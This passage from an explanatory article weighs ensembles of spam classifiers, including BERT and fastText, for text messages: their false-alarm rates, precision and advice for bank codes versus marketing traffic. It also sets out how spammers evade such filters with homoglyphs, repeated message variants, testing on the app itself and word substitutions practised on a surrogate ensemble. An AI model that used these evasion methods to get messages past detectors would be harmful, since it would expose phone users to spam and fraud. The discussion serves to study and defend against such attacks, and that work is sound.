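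The public models show the same problem. Under the minority rule, the best three caught 45.2% of spam with homoglyphs, and the best five caught 81.9%. But the share of legitimate messages flagged rose from 0.82% to 13.80%, close to the 13.02% that ngadou's BERT flagged alone. Much of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from adding a model that flags many messages of any kind. The study does not compare ensembles that differ only in their tokenizers, so its results do not show how much mixing tokenizers helps.

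False alarms matter more when spam is rare. If π is the share of spam among all messages, the share of flagged messages that really are spam is

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)).

If 500 of 10,000 messages were spam, BERT trained on nine attacks would catch about 493 of them and wrongly flag 78 legitimate messages, a precision of 86%. By the same calculation, the hybrid ensemble would have a precision of 64%. The seven-model ensemble would have a precision of 32%, meaning that about two of every three messages it flagged would be legitimate.

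For bank alerts and one-time codes, Salman and colleagues recommend the majority or consensus rule, because a blocked code can lock someone out of an account. If an operator insists on the minority rule, they advise the three-model or hybrid version. For channels with a lot of advertising, where a lost message usually matters less, they suggest the minority rule with five or seven models.

The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the majority and consensus rules, but the individual models' rates set an upper limit. The majority rule can flag a legitimate message only if fastText or BERT flags it. Those two wrongly flagged 0.34% and 0.30% of legitimate messages, so the majority rule can have flagged at most 0.64%. This is a strong reason to prefer it for bank codes, but it let through more than half of the spam with homoglyphs. The hybrid version with the minority rule would block about 29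 of every 1,000 genuine messages, which seems too many for login codes. BERT trained on nine attacks would block about eight. A bank could reduce the problem further by arranging for filters to recognize its codes by sender instead of by text.

The advice for marketing traffic is also hard to follow on an ordinary phone, where advertisements, appointments and messages from relatives arrive in the same inbox. An 11% false-alarm rate might be acceptable if the app moved suspicious messages to a folder that people check, but not if it deleted them.

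### One channel and attackers who adapt

The team tested only three apps, and its delivery test used one sending phone and one SIM card in one country. Other operators may remove hidden characters or block the messages before they reach an app. The team didn't test the operators' own filters, which also use information about the sender. A spammer who gets past an app's text check may still fail because thousands of messages from the same number look suspicious.

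An attacker can also adapt to the ensemble. Under the minority rule, the attacker must find one version of a message that every member accepts, which is harder than fooling a single model. But 11.4% of the messages with homoglyphs got past the hybrid version even though nobody had searched for edits that would defeat it. If each new version of a message had the same independent chance, at least one of ten would get through about 70% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because attempts on one message are not independent. A sender doesn't normally learn whether a recipient's app flagged a message, but anyone can install the app on their own phone, as the researchers did, and see what it flags.

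An attacker can also prepare for a mixture of models by practising on another mixture. Yuan and colleagues used an ensemble of six models to find word replacements that tended to fool other models too. Across all 63 models, these replacements succeeded 69.0% of the time on news items and 87.7% on movie reviews, without first being tested on the target models. Success rates were lower against BERT-type models, at 33.0% and 58.3%. However, the attack could replace up to 30% of the words, far more than a typical character attack changes, and nobody has shown that homoglyphs or added letters transfer equally well.

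*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes several versions of a message with the same meaning. A group of detectors scores the original and every new version, and the system combines the scores. A rewrite of "You won the slottery" might restore "lottery", giving the detectors at least one version with the usual tokens. This depends on the language model understanding the altered word. Running the language model several times for every text message would also take much more computation than running one small classifier on a phone.
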